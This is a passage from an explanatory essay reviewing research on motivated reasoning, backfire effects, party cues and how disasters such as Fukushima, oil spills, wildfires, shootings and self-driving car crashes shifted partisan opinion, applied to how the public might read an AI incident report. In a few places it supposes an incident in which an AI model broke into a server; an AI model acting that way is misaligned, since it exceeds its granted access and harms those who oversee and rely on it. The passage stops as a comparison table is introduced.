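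A better test gives people a message from which an unbiased person would learn nothing. Thaler (2020), in *The Fake News Effect*, asked about 1,000 Americans factual questions, such as how crime had changed under President Obama, and had them give answers they thought were equally likely to be too high or too low. Participants then saw a message saying that the truth was higher, or lower, than their answer, and judged whether it came from a source that was always right or one that was always wrong. Since they considered both directions equally likely, the message gave no clue to its source. Yet they judged messages that favored their own party to be 9 percentage points more likely to come from the truthful source. A second sample a year later gave the same result. This is good evidence that political motives affect judgment, at least on subjects where each party already favors an answer.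 It doesn't show how much those motives matter when a report contains real information.

Little and Nunnari (2025), in *Does Partisanship or Arguing Activate Political Motivated Reasoning?*, tested whether learning that their party supports a proposal makes people dismiss the arguments against it. If it does, an endorsement should matter more when people hear it before the arguments. Under Bayes' rule, the order should not affect what they finally believe. Little and Nunnari showed 1,500 Democrats and Republicans real ballot measures, with politicians' endorsements either before or after a reason to vote for or against. Endorsements from a participant's own party had more than twice the effect of a favorable reason, but no greater effect when they came first. People apparently took the endorsement as useful information about the measure.

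In a second study, Little and Nunnari assigned people to argue for or against a measure. Among people who learned their side only after reading the background information, those arguing for the measure were about 7% more likely to say they would vote for it than those arguing against it. Among people who knew their side from the beginning, the difference was nearly 12%. Having to argue a side seems to bias people more than belonging to a party does. If so, the politicians and commentators who argue about AI in public may read an incident report with more bias than the voters who answer polls about it.

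The same design would work for an AI incident. Researchers could tell half the participants before they read the report, and the other half afterwards, that their party's leaders had called for a crackdown. If the two halves ended up with different beliefs about the danger, that would point to motivated reasoning in a way that a difference between the parties alone would not.

### Whether party leaders have taken sides

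So far Maria and Tom have read the company's report by themselves, but most voters also hear how politicians interpret it. *The Nature and Origins of Mass Opinion*, a 1992 book by the political scientist John Zaller, gives the best-known account of how this shapes opinion. People who follow politics receive more messages from party leaders, and they tend to accept those from the side they trust. When polled, they answer from whatever accepted ideas come to mind. The effect of an event therefore depends heavily on whether party leaders agree about it.

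When leaders agree, opinion can move quickly without splitting along party lines. In 1971 President Nixon, a Republican, announced wage and price controls, and commentators across the political spectrum welcomed them. *The mainstream and polarization effects*, a chapter of Zaller's book, reports that support for controls among Republican activists rose from 37% to 82% almost overnight. Democratic activists hardly moved because most already approved, so the change brought the parties closer together. Support among the general public rose by about 10 points.

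The Vietnam War began with similar agreement, which later broke down. Zaller (2012), in *What Nature and Origins Leaves Out*, reports that between 1964 and 1966, liberals who followed politics moderately became more supportive of the war, because they mostly heard the dominant message in its favor. The best-informed liberals, who also heard the new antiwar message from liberal leaders, turned against it. If people had simply been reasoning about events in Vietnam, the two groups should not have moved in opposite directions. Zaller also cites Adam Berinsky, whose study of American wars from World War II to Iraq found that leaders' cues generally explained public support better than casualties did. If what politicians say about a war influences people more than the deaths in it, the public's reaction to a break-in at a software company probably also depends on what politicians say about it.

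A cue can change belief by changing trust, which is already part of the model. If Tom's favorite senator calls the company's report a publicity stunt, Tom may reasonably think the company is less honest. *Partisanship overcomes framing in shaping solar geoengineering perceptions* reports an experiment on proposals to cool the planet by reflecting sunlight. Respondents trusted a messenger from their own party more than one from the other party, by 1.03 points on a ten-point scale among Republicans and 1.26 among Democrats. Support for the technology itself rose by only about 0.4 points in each party. The experiment suggests that party labels affect opinion even on an unfamiliar technology, though less than they affect trust in the messenger.

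Zaller has since concluded that his book overstated how far leaders can shape opinion. Some beliefs are hard to move. Some voters, for example, changed parties when their party's position on abortion no longer suited them. Politicians also choose their positions by guessing what voters will eventually want, so the cues they send are partly a response to the public. And people who adopt their party's line on an issue don't necessarily vote on it.

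Very clear evidence can also overcome party loyalty. In the Partygate scandal, over gatherings in the British government during the COVID-19 pandemic, a damaging video came out unexpectedly while a national survey was under way. Onishi (2026), in *Little Room for Motivated Reasoning?*, found that after it appeared, even the governing party's supporters rated its handling of the pandemic lower and were less inclined to vote for it. Onishi attributes this to clear evidence of serious misconduct and little doubt about who was responsible. Viewers could also see the evidence for themselves, so it mattered less whether they trusted the people who released it. The evidence for an AI incident is usually computer logs that few voters could interpret, so most have to take someone's word for what the model did.

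## Do scientific findings harden the views of people who distrust scientists?

Large experiments have found that people usually move slightly toward the evidence, even when they start out opposed to it. People who distrust scientists might still respond to a finding by becoming more certain of the opposite, since this kind of backlash does seem to occur under some conditions. For several decades before these larger experiments, many researchers thought backlash was common. Scientists can also lose public trust in other ways.

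### Two experiments that seemed to show backlash

The idea owes much to an experiment on the death penalty. Lord, Ross and Lepper (1979), in *Biased assimilation and attitude polarization*, surveyed 151 Stanford undergraduates and picked 48 with strong and consistent views, half in favor of capital punishment and half against. Each student read about two studies that the researchers had invented, one concluding that the death penalty deters murder and the other that it doesn't.

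For each study, the students first saw a card with the result. They then read about its methods and what critics had said, and wrote a short essay evaluating it. Before and after this closer reading, they rated how much their views had changed, on a scale from −8 to 8. Although everyone read the same two studies, by the end supporters of the death penalty reported moving 1.5 points further in favor of it, and opponents reported moving 1.7 points further against it. Supporters rated the pro-deterrence study as 3.1 points better conducted than the other one, whereas opponents rated it 1.8 points worse.

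But after seeing only the result cards, both groups said they had moved toward whichever result they had just read. Supporters reported moving 1.3 points toward the death penalty after the favorable result and 0.7 points away from it after the unfavorable one. Opponents reported moving 0.4 points toward it and 0.9 points away. The groups reported moving in opposite directions only after they had read the criticisms and written their essays, so finding fault with a study may have influenced them more than its result did.

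The term "backfire effect" comes from Nyhan and Reifler (2010). *When Corrections Fail* reports four experiments in which participants read mock news articles containing a misleading claim from a politician, either with or without a correction. In the best-known experiment, 130 students read an article in which President George W. Bush implied that Iraq had possessed weapons of mass destruction before the American invasion. Conservatives who also read that investigators had found no stockpiles were more likely to believe Iraq had possessed the weapons than conservatives who read no correction. In a later experiment, 67% of conservatives who read a correction thought Bush's tax cuts had raised government revenue, compared with 36% of those who did not.

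This design was better than the Stanford one because Nyhan and Reifler randomly chose who saw the correction. But the samples were small. Only some of the 130 students were conservative, and only some of those read the correction, so the famous result comes from a few dozen people at most. When Nyhan and Reifler repeated the Iraq test with 197 students, the correction did not backfire among conservatives as a whole. It backfired only among those who considered Iraq the country's most important problem, a group the researchers singled out after they had the data. Researchers who check enough subgroups will usually find one that moved the wrong way by chance.

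### Why people seemed to harden

Guess and Coppock repeated the 1979 procedure exactly with 118 people recruited online and got almost the same results. Supporters of the death penalty reported moving 2.6 points further in favor, and opponents reported moving 3.1 points further against. But they argue that this finding doesn't show what the original researchers thought it did.

One problem is that Lord and colleagues asked people how much their views had changed. Suppose a woman rates her support for the death penalty at 6 out of 7, reads both studies and rates it at 6 again. When asked how the reading affected her, she may remember that the favorable study seemed more convincing and say that she is now more in favor. The researcher would then record a change of mind when she has only reported which side she is on. Miller, McHoskey and colleagues (1993), in *The Attitude Polarization Phenomenon*,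 found polarization on capital punishment in this kind of self-report. According to Guess and Coppock, no replication that compared people's positions before and after the reading has found it.

That seems to conflict with Kuhn and Lao's *Effects of Evidence on Attitudes* (1996), which describes polarization as a real but infrequent result of reading mixed evidence. Both can be true if a few individuals become more extreme while their group's average does not.

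The 1979 experiment also had no comparison group. All 48 students read both studies, so the researchers could not tell what the same students would have thought after reading different evidence. Guess and Coppock's 118 participants were part of a larger experiment that fixed this, in which 686 people were randomly assigned to read two studies in favor of deterrence, two against, two inconclusive ones or some mixture. People who read more evidence for deterrence came to believe in it more, whichever side they had started on.

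The experiment also shows that people can criticize a study and still learn from it. Opponents of the death penalty rated pro-deterrence studies as less convincing, as the Stanford students had, but each one they read raised their belief in deterrence by about 0.3 points on a seven-point scale.

Backlash may also have seemed common because an experiment can demonstrate it but can't rule it out. Guess and Coppock suggest that this imbalance may have made findings of backlash more visible in published research.

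### Larger experiments

Thomas Wood and Ethan Porter made the most direct attempt to reproduce the backfire effect. In *The Elusive Backfire Effect* (2019), they report five experiments in which more than 10,000 people read corrections on 52 issues. Although they chose issues on which partisans should have been most likely to resist correction, no correction reliably made people more wrong. Guess and Coppock note that an earlier version, which covered 36 issues, found evidence of backfire on one. With that many tests, one such result could easily be chance.

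Corrections deal with facts, and people might give up a false fact more easily than a political position. Guess and Coppock tested both. Their first experiment surveyed a nationally representative sample of 2,122 Americans about ten days after a gunman killed 49 people at a nightclub in Orlando, when the country was arguing about gun laws. Some participants saw graphs from an invented academic study showing that states with stricter gun laws had less gun violence, others saw graphs showing the reverse, and the rest saw no graphs. The second experiment showed 1,169 people a pair of videos about the minimum wage, and the third was the one on the death penalty.

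The table shows the main results for people who already favored each policy and people who opposed it. The minimum-wage figures compare people who saw two videos arguing the same side with people who saw one from each side. The death-penalty figures compare people who read two studies supporting the deterrent effect with people who read two against it.

| Evidence | What changed | Already in favor | Already opposed |
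|---|---|---|---|
| Study against gun control | Support for stricter gun laws | −7 points | −3 points |
| Videos for a higher minimum wage | Preferred hourly wage | +$1.40 | +$0.60 |
| Videos against a higher minimum wage | Preferred hourly wage | −$1.70 | −$0.70 |
| Studies showing deterrence | Belief that the death penalty reduces crime (1 to 7) | +1.0 | +1.0 |
| Studies showing deterrence | Support for the death penalty (1 to 7) | +0.7 | +0.2 |

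Every figure shows views moving in the direction of the evidence. After seeing the study against gun control, supporters of gun control moved further toward the study's conclusion than opponents did. If backlash were common, they should have become more supportive of gun control instead. Across all three experiments, 23 of 24 estimates were in the direction of the evidence. Guess and Coppock also found no backlash when they divided people by party or ideology, or when they looked only at those with extreme views.

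The 3-point change among opponents of gun control and the small change in opponents' support for the death penalty are estimated so imprecisely that both could be zero. For these groups, the experiments rule out a large backlash but don't show that anyone was persuaded. Opponents of the death penalty changed their minds about deterrence as much as supporters did but barely changed their position on executions, perhaps because most of them had other reasons for opposing the death penalty.

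Guess and Coppock used a statistical model to estimate each participant's response from their age, party, initial opinion and other characteristics. The model predicted that 93% would move toward supportive evidence and 77% toward opposing evidence. None of the predicted movements away from the evidence was clearly different from zero. *Errata on Guess and Coppock (2020)* lists eight later corrections, none of which changes a conclusion, and reports that rerunning the model raises the 93% figure to about 98% to 99.6%.

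Coppock found the same pattern across many more experiments in *Persuasion in Parallel*. Together with Wood and Porter's results, this is strong evidence that backlash is rare when people read calm, factual material. The evidence is weaker for people who distrust scientists, because these experiments mostly grouped people by their opinion on an issue, and someone can oppose gun control without distrusting researchers.

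### When people do harden

Defenders of the older view could reasonably reply to these results that people may care too little about the minimum wage to show a backlash. Velez and Liu (2025), in *Confronting Core Issues*, therefore asked participants to name an issue they cared about deeply and state their position on it. The answers covered 66 topics. The language model GPT-3 then wrote arguments against each participant's position.

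In Velez and Liu's first two experiments, participants read short arguments for their position, against it, or both. Some were even encouraged to think about the arguments in light of what they already believed. Participants spent more time on the arguments they disagreed with and were more likely to disparage them, as theories of motivated reasoning predict. But their views did not harden, and if anything changed, they became slightly less certain.

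In the third experiment, some participants read a paragraph that disagreed passionately but politely with their position, while others read an unrelated text. The opposing paragraph weakened its readers' agreement with their own position by about half a point on a seven-point scale. This is a sizable effect for a single paragraph, especially on an issue that people had chosen because it mattered to them.

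In the fourth experiment, Velez and Liu told the model to attack what each participant had said. Someone who favored free public college read a reply that began, "It is absolutely absurd to suggest that public universities should be tuition free," and went on to accuse people of expecting handouts. Most participants had already given the highest possible answer on ordinary opinion scales, so the researchers also devised two new measures. These asked how willing people were to defend their position in, for example, a public interview, and what sacrifices they would make to support it. After reading the attack, participants scored about 0.2 points higher on both.

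The fifth experiment compared hostile and polite arguments directly, with 1,922 participants. The hostile argument again made people about 0.2 points more willing to bear costs, but this time it did not affect their willingness to defend their position in public. The polite argument made people 0.22 points less willing to defend their position in public. It also made them 0.09 points more willing to bear costs, but that increase could be due to chance, as could the difference between the two arguments on this measure.

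This is the best recent evidence that hardening can occur, but it is fairly weak. Both effects are small, and only one held up when Velez and Liu repeated the test. They also concern how hard people would fight for a position. Someone who is more willing to defend free college after an insult has not necessarily become more wrong about any fact. Still, the results suggest two conditions for hardening: people already care strongly about the issue, and someone attacks their view with contempt.

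A typical report of an AI incident meets neither condition, because few Americans rank AI high among the country's problems and technical reports rarely insult their readers. But a columnist might use the incident to call everyone who had doubted the danger a fool. The few readers who feel strongly about AI could then harden their views in response to the column while still accepting the report's findings.

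### What agreement among scientists does

Climate change provides a more direct test, because some people distrust the scientists who study it. Researchers have often tried telling people that 97% of climate scientists agree that human-caused climate change is happening. The theory behind this, the Gateway Belief Model, is that people who learn how much scientists agree will change their own beliefs, then worry more, and finally support more action.

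*A 27-country test of communicating the scientific consensus on climate change* tested the message on 10,527 people on six continents. About a third read the 97% figure, a third read an unrelated message, and a third read a longer version adding that 88% of experts consider climate change a crisis. Beforehand, participants guessed on average that 85% of climate scientists agreed.

The researchers measured effects in standard deviations, which compare a change with the ordinary spread of people's answers. The last column of the table shows where the average reader of the message would rank among 100 people who hadn't seen it, counting up from the lowest score. A rank of 50th means the message had no effect. The ranks are approximate because they assume that answers follow a bell curve.

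| Outcome of the 97% message | Effect (standard deviations) | Average reader's rank |
|---|---|---|
| Perceived agreement among scientists | 0.47 | 68th |
| Belief that climate change is happening | 0.06 | 52nd |
| Belief that humans are the main cause | 0.10 | 54th |
| Worry | 0.05 | 52nd |
| Support for public action | 0.02 | 51st |

The message was good at teaching people what scientists think (the first row), but it only slightly changed what people themselves believed and how worried they were. The evidence leaned weakly against any direct effect on support for action. The longer version did no better. Some earlier studies, mostly American, did find an effect on policy support, so that question isn't settled.

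People with low trust in climate scientists changed their estimate of scientific agreement more than people with high trust, as did people on the political right. This is good evidence against backlash, since these groups should have resisted most. But the researchers tested the role of trust only for this estimate, the outcome in the first row. Someone who thinks climate scientists repeat one another to protect their funding could accept that 97% of them agree without becoming more convinced that the climate is changing.

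Researchers recruited convenience samples online, and 68% of participants had a university degree. The samples probably left out people who distrust scientists enough to avoid surveys run by universities.

The most important recent replication, *A registered report megastudy on the persuasiveness of the most-cited climate messages* (Voelkel, Ashokkumar and colleagues, 2026), tested ten well-known messages on 13,544 people in the United States. Six of the messages changed several attitudes by 1 to 4 percentage points, and the effects differed little between Democrats and Republicans. None of the ten increased donations to environmental organizations. Messages about scientific agreement had the strongest effect on whether people believed that the world had warmed, but the effect was only a few points, according to Stanford Graduate School of Business' *How to Talk About Climate Change Across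 Political Divides*.

Some evidence points the other way. Anthropocene's *The first megastudy of climate messages hints at what motivates different audiences* (2024) describes an experiment with more than 59,000 participants in 63 countries, in which a message about scientific agreement raised support for climate policy in Romania but lowered it in Canada. The Canadian result could be real backlash, but researchers who examine 63 countries separately should expect a few misleading results. The 27-country test, which included Canada, also found no sign that the message's effect on policy support varied between countries.

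Hearing that scientists agree may also persuade people partly by improving their opinion of scientists. *Learning from and about scientists* reports a nationally representative survey experiment with 2,545 Americans, in which people who learned about the consensus also revised their view of climate scientists' credibility, especially their skill. This change accounted for up to about 40% of the message's effect on belief in human-caused climate change. The message can therefore also increase trust somewhat among people who distrust scientists, at least if they doubted scientists' competence. People seem to doubt AI scientists' trustworthiness and prudence more than their skill, so a similar message might do less to increase trust in them.

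It would also be harder to write, because AI researchers don't agree about the danger of AI the way climate scientists agree about warming. Earlier climate research cited in the 27-country test found that even a little perceived disagreement among scientists can weaken this kind of message. AI researchers could more easily agree on a narrow fact, such as whether a particular model broke into a particular server.

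### What damages the messenger

Scientific findings seldom make people trust science less, but what scientists do outside their research can. In 2020, the journal *Nature* endorsed Joe Biden for president. Floyd Zhang told a randomly chosen group of Americans about the endorsement (*Political endorsement by Nature and trust in scientific expertise during COVID-19*, 2023). Trump supporters who learned of it trusted *Nature* much less and were less likely to request its articles about COVID-19 vaccines when offered them. Their trust in scientists generally also fell. Biden supporters gained little or no trust, and Zhang found little evidence that the endorsement changed anyone's opinion of either candidate.

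This is a stronger case of backlash than most of those above, although people lost trust in the source rather than rejecting a scientific claim. The change in behavior makes it more convincing, because declining an article about vaccines goes further than giving a survey answer, which may only be meant to annoy the researcher. An endorsement that lowers trust in a source also reduces what readers learn from its later reporting.

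The evidence from the "Climategate" scandal is less clear. In November 2009, someone released thousands of emails taken from a British climate research center, and critics said the emails showed scientists manipulating data. Official inquiries later found no fraud. *Climategate, Public Opinion, and the Loss of Trust* (Leiserowitz et al., 2013) compared national surveys from 2008 and 2010 and found that Americans' belief in global warming and their trust in scientists had both declined. Trust fell mainly among conservatives and people with strongly individualistic values.

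However, the researchers judged the effect of the emails partly by asking people who had heard of them how the news had changed their views, which was also the weakness of the 1979 experiment. A conservative who had never trusted climate scientists could easily have said that the emails made him trust them less. Leiserowitz and colleagues acknowledge that a bad economy, unusual weather and a new president could also explain some of the decline. Even after the scandal, Americans trusted scientists more than any other source on global warming.

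Scientists may also lose trust when they tell people what to do. *Megastudy testing 20 information interventions to strengthen trust in climate scientists*, a plan for a large American experiment, cites a 2020 study in which people trusted climate scientists less after reading that individuals or governments needed to change their behavior. The plan also notes that there is little evidence on which messages raise trust. If the 2020 finding also applies to AI, an evaluator who reports an incident and calls for a new law in the same document could make readers who dislike the law doubt the incident.

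### When a party leader opposes the argument

Most of the experiments described so far left out politicians, but Tappin, Berinsky and Rand included them in *Partisans' receptivity to persuasive messaging is undiminished by countervailing party leader cues* (2023). They gave 4,531 American partisans arguments and evidence on 24 policy issues and told some of them that their own party's leader, Donald Trump or Joe Biden, took the opposite position. If party loyalty makes people unreceptive to arguments, the messages should have failed to persuade those who knew their leader disagreed.

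The arguments worked about as well as before. The leader's position also affected people's opinions, often more than the arguments did, but people seemed to treat it as a separate piece of information. Suppose an argument raises support for a policy by 4 points among Republicans, and news of Trump's opposition lowers it by 7. Support will be 3 points lower among Republicans who hear both than among those who hear neither. In a poll, this would look like backlash against the argument, but without the argument, support would have fallen by 7 points.

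Velez and Liu cite this result as support for Coppock's view, because Coppock's own experiments had excluded such cues. The result also fits Little and Nunnari's finding that an endorsement has no more influence when people hear it before the arguments than after. These experiments suggest that evidence about an AI incident would still persuade some people even if their party's leaders dismissed it. But a leader's opposition could outweigh the evidence, particularly if people hear it every day and read the evidence only once.

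Tappin and colleagues tested positions on policy, and Trump and Biden were already very familiar to all participants. Telling a Republican that Trump opposes a tax is different from Trump saying that the incident never happened. A leader who disputes the facts gives supporters a reason to distrust the report itself, and the experiment does not show how persuasive an argument would remain in that case.

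### From experiments to the news

Experimental effects also fade. Guess and Coppock questioned participants in the minimum-wage and death-penalty experiments again at least ten days later and found that the effects had weakened but remained, and that no backlash had developed. In an earlier work based on 20 survey experiments, *Positive, Small, Homogeneous, and Durable* (2016), Coppock calls such effects durable. That seems generous, because by Coppock's later estimate, an argument that initially moves people by five points would have an effect of about two points after ten days, too little for most national polls to detect.

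News coverage could have a larger effect by repeating the message, though each repetition would probably add less than the last. In the 27-country test, people who had already heard the message learned less from it.

People also choose what news they see, whereas a survey experiment shows the evidence to everyone. Guess and Coppock say this could keep their results from applying outside experiments. They cite research showing that many people avoid all political news and watch entertainment instead. Only fairly small groups seem to stick to news that suits their side. For most people, then, the most likely reason a report doesn't change their minds is that they never see it.

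People who do see a finding will often hear the other side too. *New evidence for the Gateway (mis)Belief Model* (Dolan, 2025) reports a study in which even brief exposure to climate misinformation made people think scientists agreed less, which in turn tended to lower their belief in human-caused climate change. So distrustful people can move away from a finding without any backlash against it, because they hear more from people who deny it.

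Few experiments have tested these messages outside surveys. In *Consensus Messaging Shifts Beliefs About Climate Change in a Field Experiment* (2026), beliefs shifted after research assistants went to people's homes and read them a script about climate change. This is encouraging, but the experiment involved only 158 people, and most political news doesn't come from a polite visitor at the door.

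Guess and Coppock's gun-control experiment probably came closest to the conditions of a major news story, because participants had just spent days hearing about the Orlando shooting and what politicians wanted to do about it. Evidence about gun laws hardly changed their views on specific policies in either direction, even though the minimum-wage videos changed people's views considerably. Guess and Coppock suggest that the timing may explain the difference. If so, a new technical report released at the height of a public argument about AI would be more likely to leave people's views unchanged than to harden them.

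## What did past disasters do to partisan opinion?

Studies of disasters capture the news coverage and political argument that survey experiments leave out, but researchers cannot randomly assign people to live through an oil spill. Instead, they compare people interviewed shortly before and after a disaster, or people who live near it and far from it. The first comparison can mislead because opinion may already have been changing, and the second because people who live near an oil field differ from other people in more than their exposure to spills.

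Disasters often move opinion in the expected direction, at least for a few months, but the parties don't always move together. The Fukushima accident brought supporters of different German parties closer together, but some researchers think mass shootings push Democrats and Republicans in opposite directions.

### Nuclear accidents

The three best-known nuclear power plant accidents were Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania (1979), Chernobyl in Soviet Ukraine (1986) and Fukushima in Japan (2011). In lecture slides on these accidents, Poortinga (2014) describes a rebound effect, in which support for nuclear power falls after an accident and later recovers. Poortinga also cites research after Chernobyl in which people who favored nuclear power were less likely to change their views. If opponents became more firmly opposed while supporters kept their views, the two groups moved further apart without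 supporters becoming more favorable to nuclear power.

Recovery can also be incomplete. *The changing risk perception towards nuclear power in China after the Fukushima accident* reports surveys of one area of China. In the last survey, three years after the accident, acceptance of nuclear power had partly recovered, as had trust, but people had become much less tolerant of serious incidents.

Fukushima is the accident with the best international data. An earthquake and tsunami cut off power to the plant's cooling systems on March 11, 2011, and three reactors melted down. *Public opinion change after the Fukushima nuclear accident* (Latré, Perko and Thijssen, 2017) analyzed a survey of 23,331 people in 41 countries other than Japan, all interviewed within about a month of the accident. Support for nuclear energy fell from 51% to 46.5%. It fell in every country except Spain, with drops ranging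 from 1 point in Colombia to 19 points in Iraq. The analysis excluded Morocco, where support rose by 20 points, as an outlier.

The "before" figure comes from people's memories. Pollsters asked respondents for their current view, then whether they had heard about the accident, and only then what they had thought before it. Latré and colleagues acknowledge that this probably exaggerated the change. The same kind of self-report made the 1979 death-penalty experiment misleading. However, Latré and colleagues counted only people who switched sides, so they missed anyone who went from mild to strong opposition.

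The national circumstances that researchers have measured explain little of why Iraqis reacted so much more than Colombians. Support fell by similar amounts whether or not a country produced nuclear power or had a free press. It fell more in countries close to Japan, but only because of large drops in a few of its neighbors. It also fell more in countries that were building reactors, but that result depended on China and Russia. An earlier analysis of the same survey had found that support fell more in countries farther from Japan. A later reanalysis, *The Fukushima accident and public perceptions about nuclear power around the globe*, found that national characteristics explained little apart from a country's dependence on nuclear power, which Latré and colleagues had found made no difference.

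Germany's response to the Fukushima nuclear accident is informative about party politics. *Natural Disaster, Environmental Concerns, Well-Being and Policy Action* (Goebel, Krekel and colleagues, 2014) used an annual survey of the same people in Germany. The accident happened partway through the 2011 interviews, so the study compared people questioned before and after it. The share who were very concerned about environmental protection rose by 6 or 7 percentage points, from about 28%. Concern about crime, health and the economy did not change, so the accident was very likely the cause.

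Chancellor Angela Merkel's conservative-led government had supported nuclear power, but three days after the Fukushima accident it announced a temporary shutdown of Germany's oldest reactors. On May 30, it announced that those reactors would stay closed and the rest would close by 2022. Parliament passed the law with 513 of 600 votes. Environmental concern fell by 8 or 9 points after the announcement, roughly back to where it had started.

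Goebel and colleagues attribute at least part of this fall to the new policy. Their best evidence is that concern rose by 10 to 12 points after Chernobyl, when Germany did not abandon nuclear power, and from 1987 to 1989 was still 4 to 10 points above its earlier level. This is suggestive, but fallout from Chernobyl reached Germany and gave people a reason to stay worried. Concern after Fukushima had also begun to fall before the May announcement. Goebel and colleagues compare Germany with Switzerland, where environmental concern stayed higher through the end of 2011. But they list Switzerland among the countries phasing out nuclear power, so it is not a good example of a country that kept its policy unchanged.

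Supporters of the Green Party, which had opposed nuclear power since the early 1980s, did not become more concerned after Fukushima. Goebel and colleagues suggest that this is because most of them were already very concerned. But that was true of only 53%, so nearly half could still have become more concerned. Other Germans did become more concerned, which narrowed the gap between them and the Greens. Sympathy for the Green Party rose by 1.7 points after the accident, and support for the governing parties rose by the same amount after they announced the phase-out. Once the government had adopted its opponents' policy, its supporters no longer had party loyalty as a reason to defend nuclear power.

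### The Deepwater Horizon oil spill

On April 20, 2010, an explosion on the Deepwater Horizon drilling rig in the Gulf of Mexico killed 11 workers and started an oil spill that lasted about three months. Largely the same Americans answered a survey in September 2008 and again in the fall of 2010. Opposition to offshore drilling rose from 24% to 35% and strong support fell from 44% to 20%, but most people still favored drilling.

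The spill probably caused only part of this change. The first interviews took place during a presidential campaign, when high gas prices had made drilling popular. More frequent polls show that opposition to drilling jumped in the weeks after the explosion and had mostly fallen back by August, although it stayed somewhat higher than before.

People in regions that depended on the oil industry became more favorable to drilling after the spill than people elsewhere did, according to research by Bishop that Latré and colleagues cite. In 2008, people in places with many offshore oil jobs had held much the same views on drilling as similar people elsewhere, but by late 2010 they were clearly more supportive. The Obama administration had suspended deepwater drilling until October, which gave them a practical reason to think about jobs. Living in a county where oil had washed ashore made no detectable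 difference.

Among people who gave the same answer in 2008 about whether they supported drilling, Democrats were more likely than Republicans to oppose it in 2010. This doesn't show that the gap between the parties grew, because people's answers vary between interviews and tend to move back toward their party's usual position.

### Wildfires and extreme weather

Wildfires are a stricter test of whether direct experience can overcome party. In *Wildfire Exposure Increases Pro-Environment Voting within Democratic but Not Republican Areas*, Hazlett and Mildenberger (2020) studied votes on costly climate-related ballot measures in California. A recent fire within 5 kilometers raised support by 5 or 6 percentage points, and the effect faded to almost nothing beyond 15 kilometers. The effect was concentrated in areas that voted Democratic and was close to zero in heavily Republican areas.

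The main strength of this research is that it measured how people voted on policies that would cost them money, which is more convincing than what people say in surveys. But it compared areas rather than people, so it can't show how individual Republicans responded. Republican areas also contain Democrats, and residents of those areas may differ from other Californians in ways besides party.

*Baptism by Wildfire* (2021) matched individuals' survey answers to their exposure to fire and smoke. Reporting on the Stanford survey, Stanford News (2020) said that personal experience with wildfires might narrow the partisan gap over climate policy. This may be compatible with the voting results, even though the two seem to conflict. The Stanford researchers were interested in policies for adapting to climate change, and a Republican who doubts that humans are warming the planet can still want protection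 from wildfires.

Other kinds of extreme weather have weaker effects. *How will climate change shape climate opinion?* (Howe, Marlon and colleagues, 2019) reviewed 73 papers and found mixed evidence, with some support for a weak effect of local temperature and extreme events. The papers measured weather and opinion in so many ways that they were hard to compare. In one of the larger studies since then, Gärtner and Schoen (2021) combined repeated interviews of up to 18,010 German voters with records from 514 weather stations. They found that unusual local weather did not affect whether people saw climate change as a political problem.

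One reason may be that people have to decide what caused the weather. *Extreme weather experience and climate change opinion* (Howe, 2021) suggests that extreme weather may reinforce the views of people who already worry about climate change, while people who don't worry may think it had another cause. In Wyoming, Democrats and Republicans had lived through much the same weather, but an estimated 53% of Democrats and 14% of Republicans said they had personally experienced the effects of global warming, according to Skeptical Science, a website about climate research.

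### Mass shootings

Researchers disagree most sharply about mass shootings. Newman and Hartman (2019), in *Mass Shootings and Public Support for Gun Control*, matched records of shootings to a large national survey from 2010. People who lived closer to a shooting were more likely to favor stricter gun laws, and the effect was similar for Democrats and Republicans. The effect varied with how often shootings had happened nearby, how deadly they were and how recently they had happened.

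David Barney and Brian Schaffner reexamined how mass shootings affect opinion on gun control. According to Tufts Now's *Why Mass Shootings Don't Lead to Gun Control* (2019), they found that after a shooting, Democrats became more likely to support gun control and Republicans became more inclined to support fewer regulations. These changes canceled out, so opinion among the public as a whole did not move.

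Both pairs of researchers used data from the same national survey project, so they disagree mainly because they analyzed it differently. A survey taken at one time compares different people. If shootings are more common near big cities, and people in big cities already favor gun control, then people who live near shootings will be more likely to support gun control even if no shooting changed anyone's mind. Barney and Schaffner reduced this problem by comparing each person's answers with their earlier ones. Newman and Hartman had also checked their result with repeated interviews, but over a shorter period.

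Repeated interviews can also miss the effect of an event that happened before the first interview. Suppose half the people in a city favor stricter gun laws, a shooting in 2008 raises this to 56%, and a second shooting in 2011 has no further effect. A panel that starts in 2010 will show no change after the 2011 shooting, and researchers could wrongly conclude that shootings don't affect opinion. In their reply, Newman and Hartman argue that such earlier exposure matters. They reanalyzed the panels and again found more support for gun control among people who lived within 100 miles of a shooting. They acknowledge that Barney and Schaffner had included a measure of shootings over the previous ten years.

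Earlier exposure is a reasonable explanation for why average opinion didn't change in Barney and Schaffner's study, but it can't easily explain why Republicans moved away from gun control. People who had already reacted should have stayed where they were. Baxter-King notes in a recent paper on gun violence that later research has found mixed results, even when researchers used the same data. Any average effect on people who live near a shooting is probably small, and nobody knows whether Republicans become more or less favorable to gun control.

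Even if Republicans did move away from gun control, calling this backlash would be debatable, because the term assumes that a shooting is evidence for stricter laws. Newman and Hartman recount that after the 2012 shooting at Sandy Hook Elementary School, the National Rifle Association argued that the country needed more armed and qualified people to stop gunmen. Someone who believes this can accept every fact about a shooting and conclude from it that gun laws should be looser. School shootings may be an exception to the partisan pattern, since some evidence suggests that they raise support for gun laws in both parties.

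### Automated vehicles

Self-driving cars are the nearest precedent for a machine that makes its own decisions and visibly hurts someone. In March 2018, an Uber test vehicle in self-driving mode struck and killed Elaine Herzberg as she walked her bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. Days later, a driver died in California when his Tesla crashed with its driver-assistance system on.

The motoring organization AAA regularly asks American drivers whether they would be afraid to ride in a fully self-driving car. The share who said yes fell from 78% in early 2017 to 63% late that year. It rose to 73% in April 2018, after the two fatal crashes, and was still 71% a year after them. The crashes look like they had a lasting effect of about 10 points only if the early 2017 figure is left out.

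A later incident changed opinion even less. In October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless taxi run by Cruise, which dragged her about 20 feet. California suspended Cruise's driverless permits and accused it of withholding video of the incident. In AAA's surveys, 68% of drivers were afraid of self-driving cars in early 2023 and 66% in early 2024. The figure fell to 61% in early 2025, as Cruise's rival Waymo was expanding its taxi service.

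AAA asked about fear rather than regulation and reported differences by age and sex but not by party, so its surveys can't show whether Democrats and Republicans reacted alike. Blame was also mixed in both the Uber and Cruise crashes. Federal investigators found that Uber's safety driver had been looking at her phone and that the company had managed safety poorly, so people could blame the driver, the company or the software. In the Cruise crash, a human driver caused the first collision.

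### When do the parties respond together?

Some disasters produce a shared response and others a partisan one. The difference might depend on whether the parties had already taken sides, whether the harm was undeniable, whether the cause and blame were clear, and whether people were personally affected. The table compares five cases on two of these conditions. The middle columns are judgments, and other readers might disagree with some of them.

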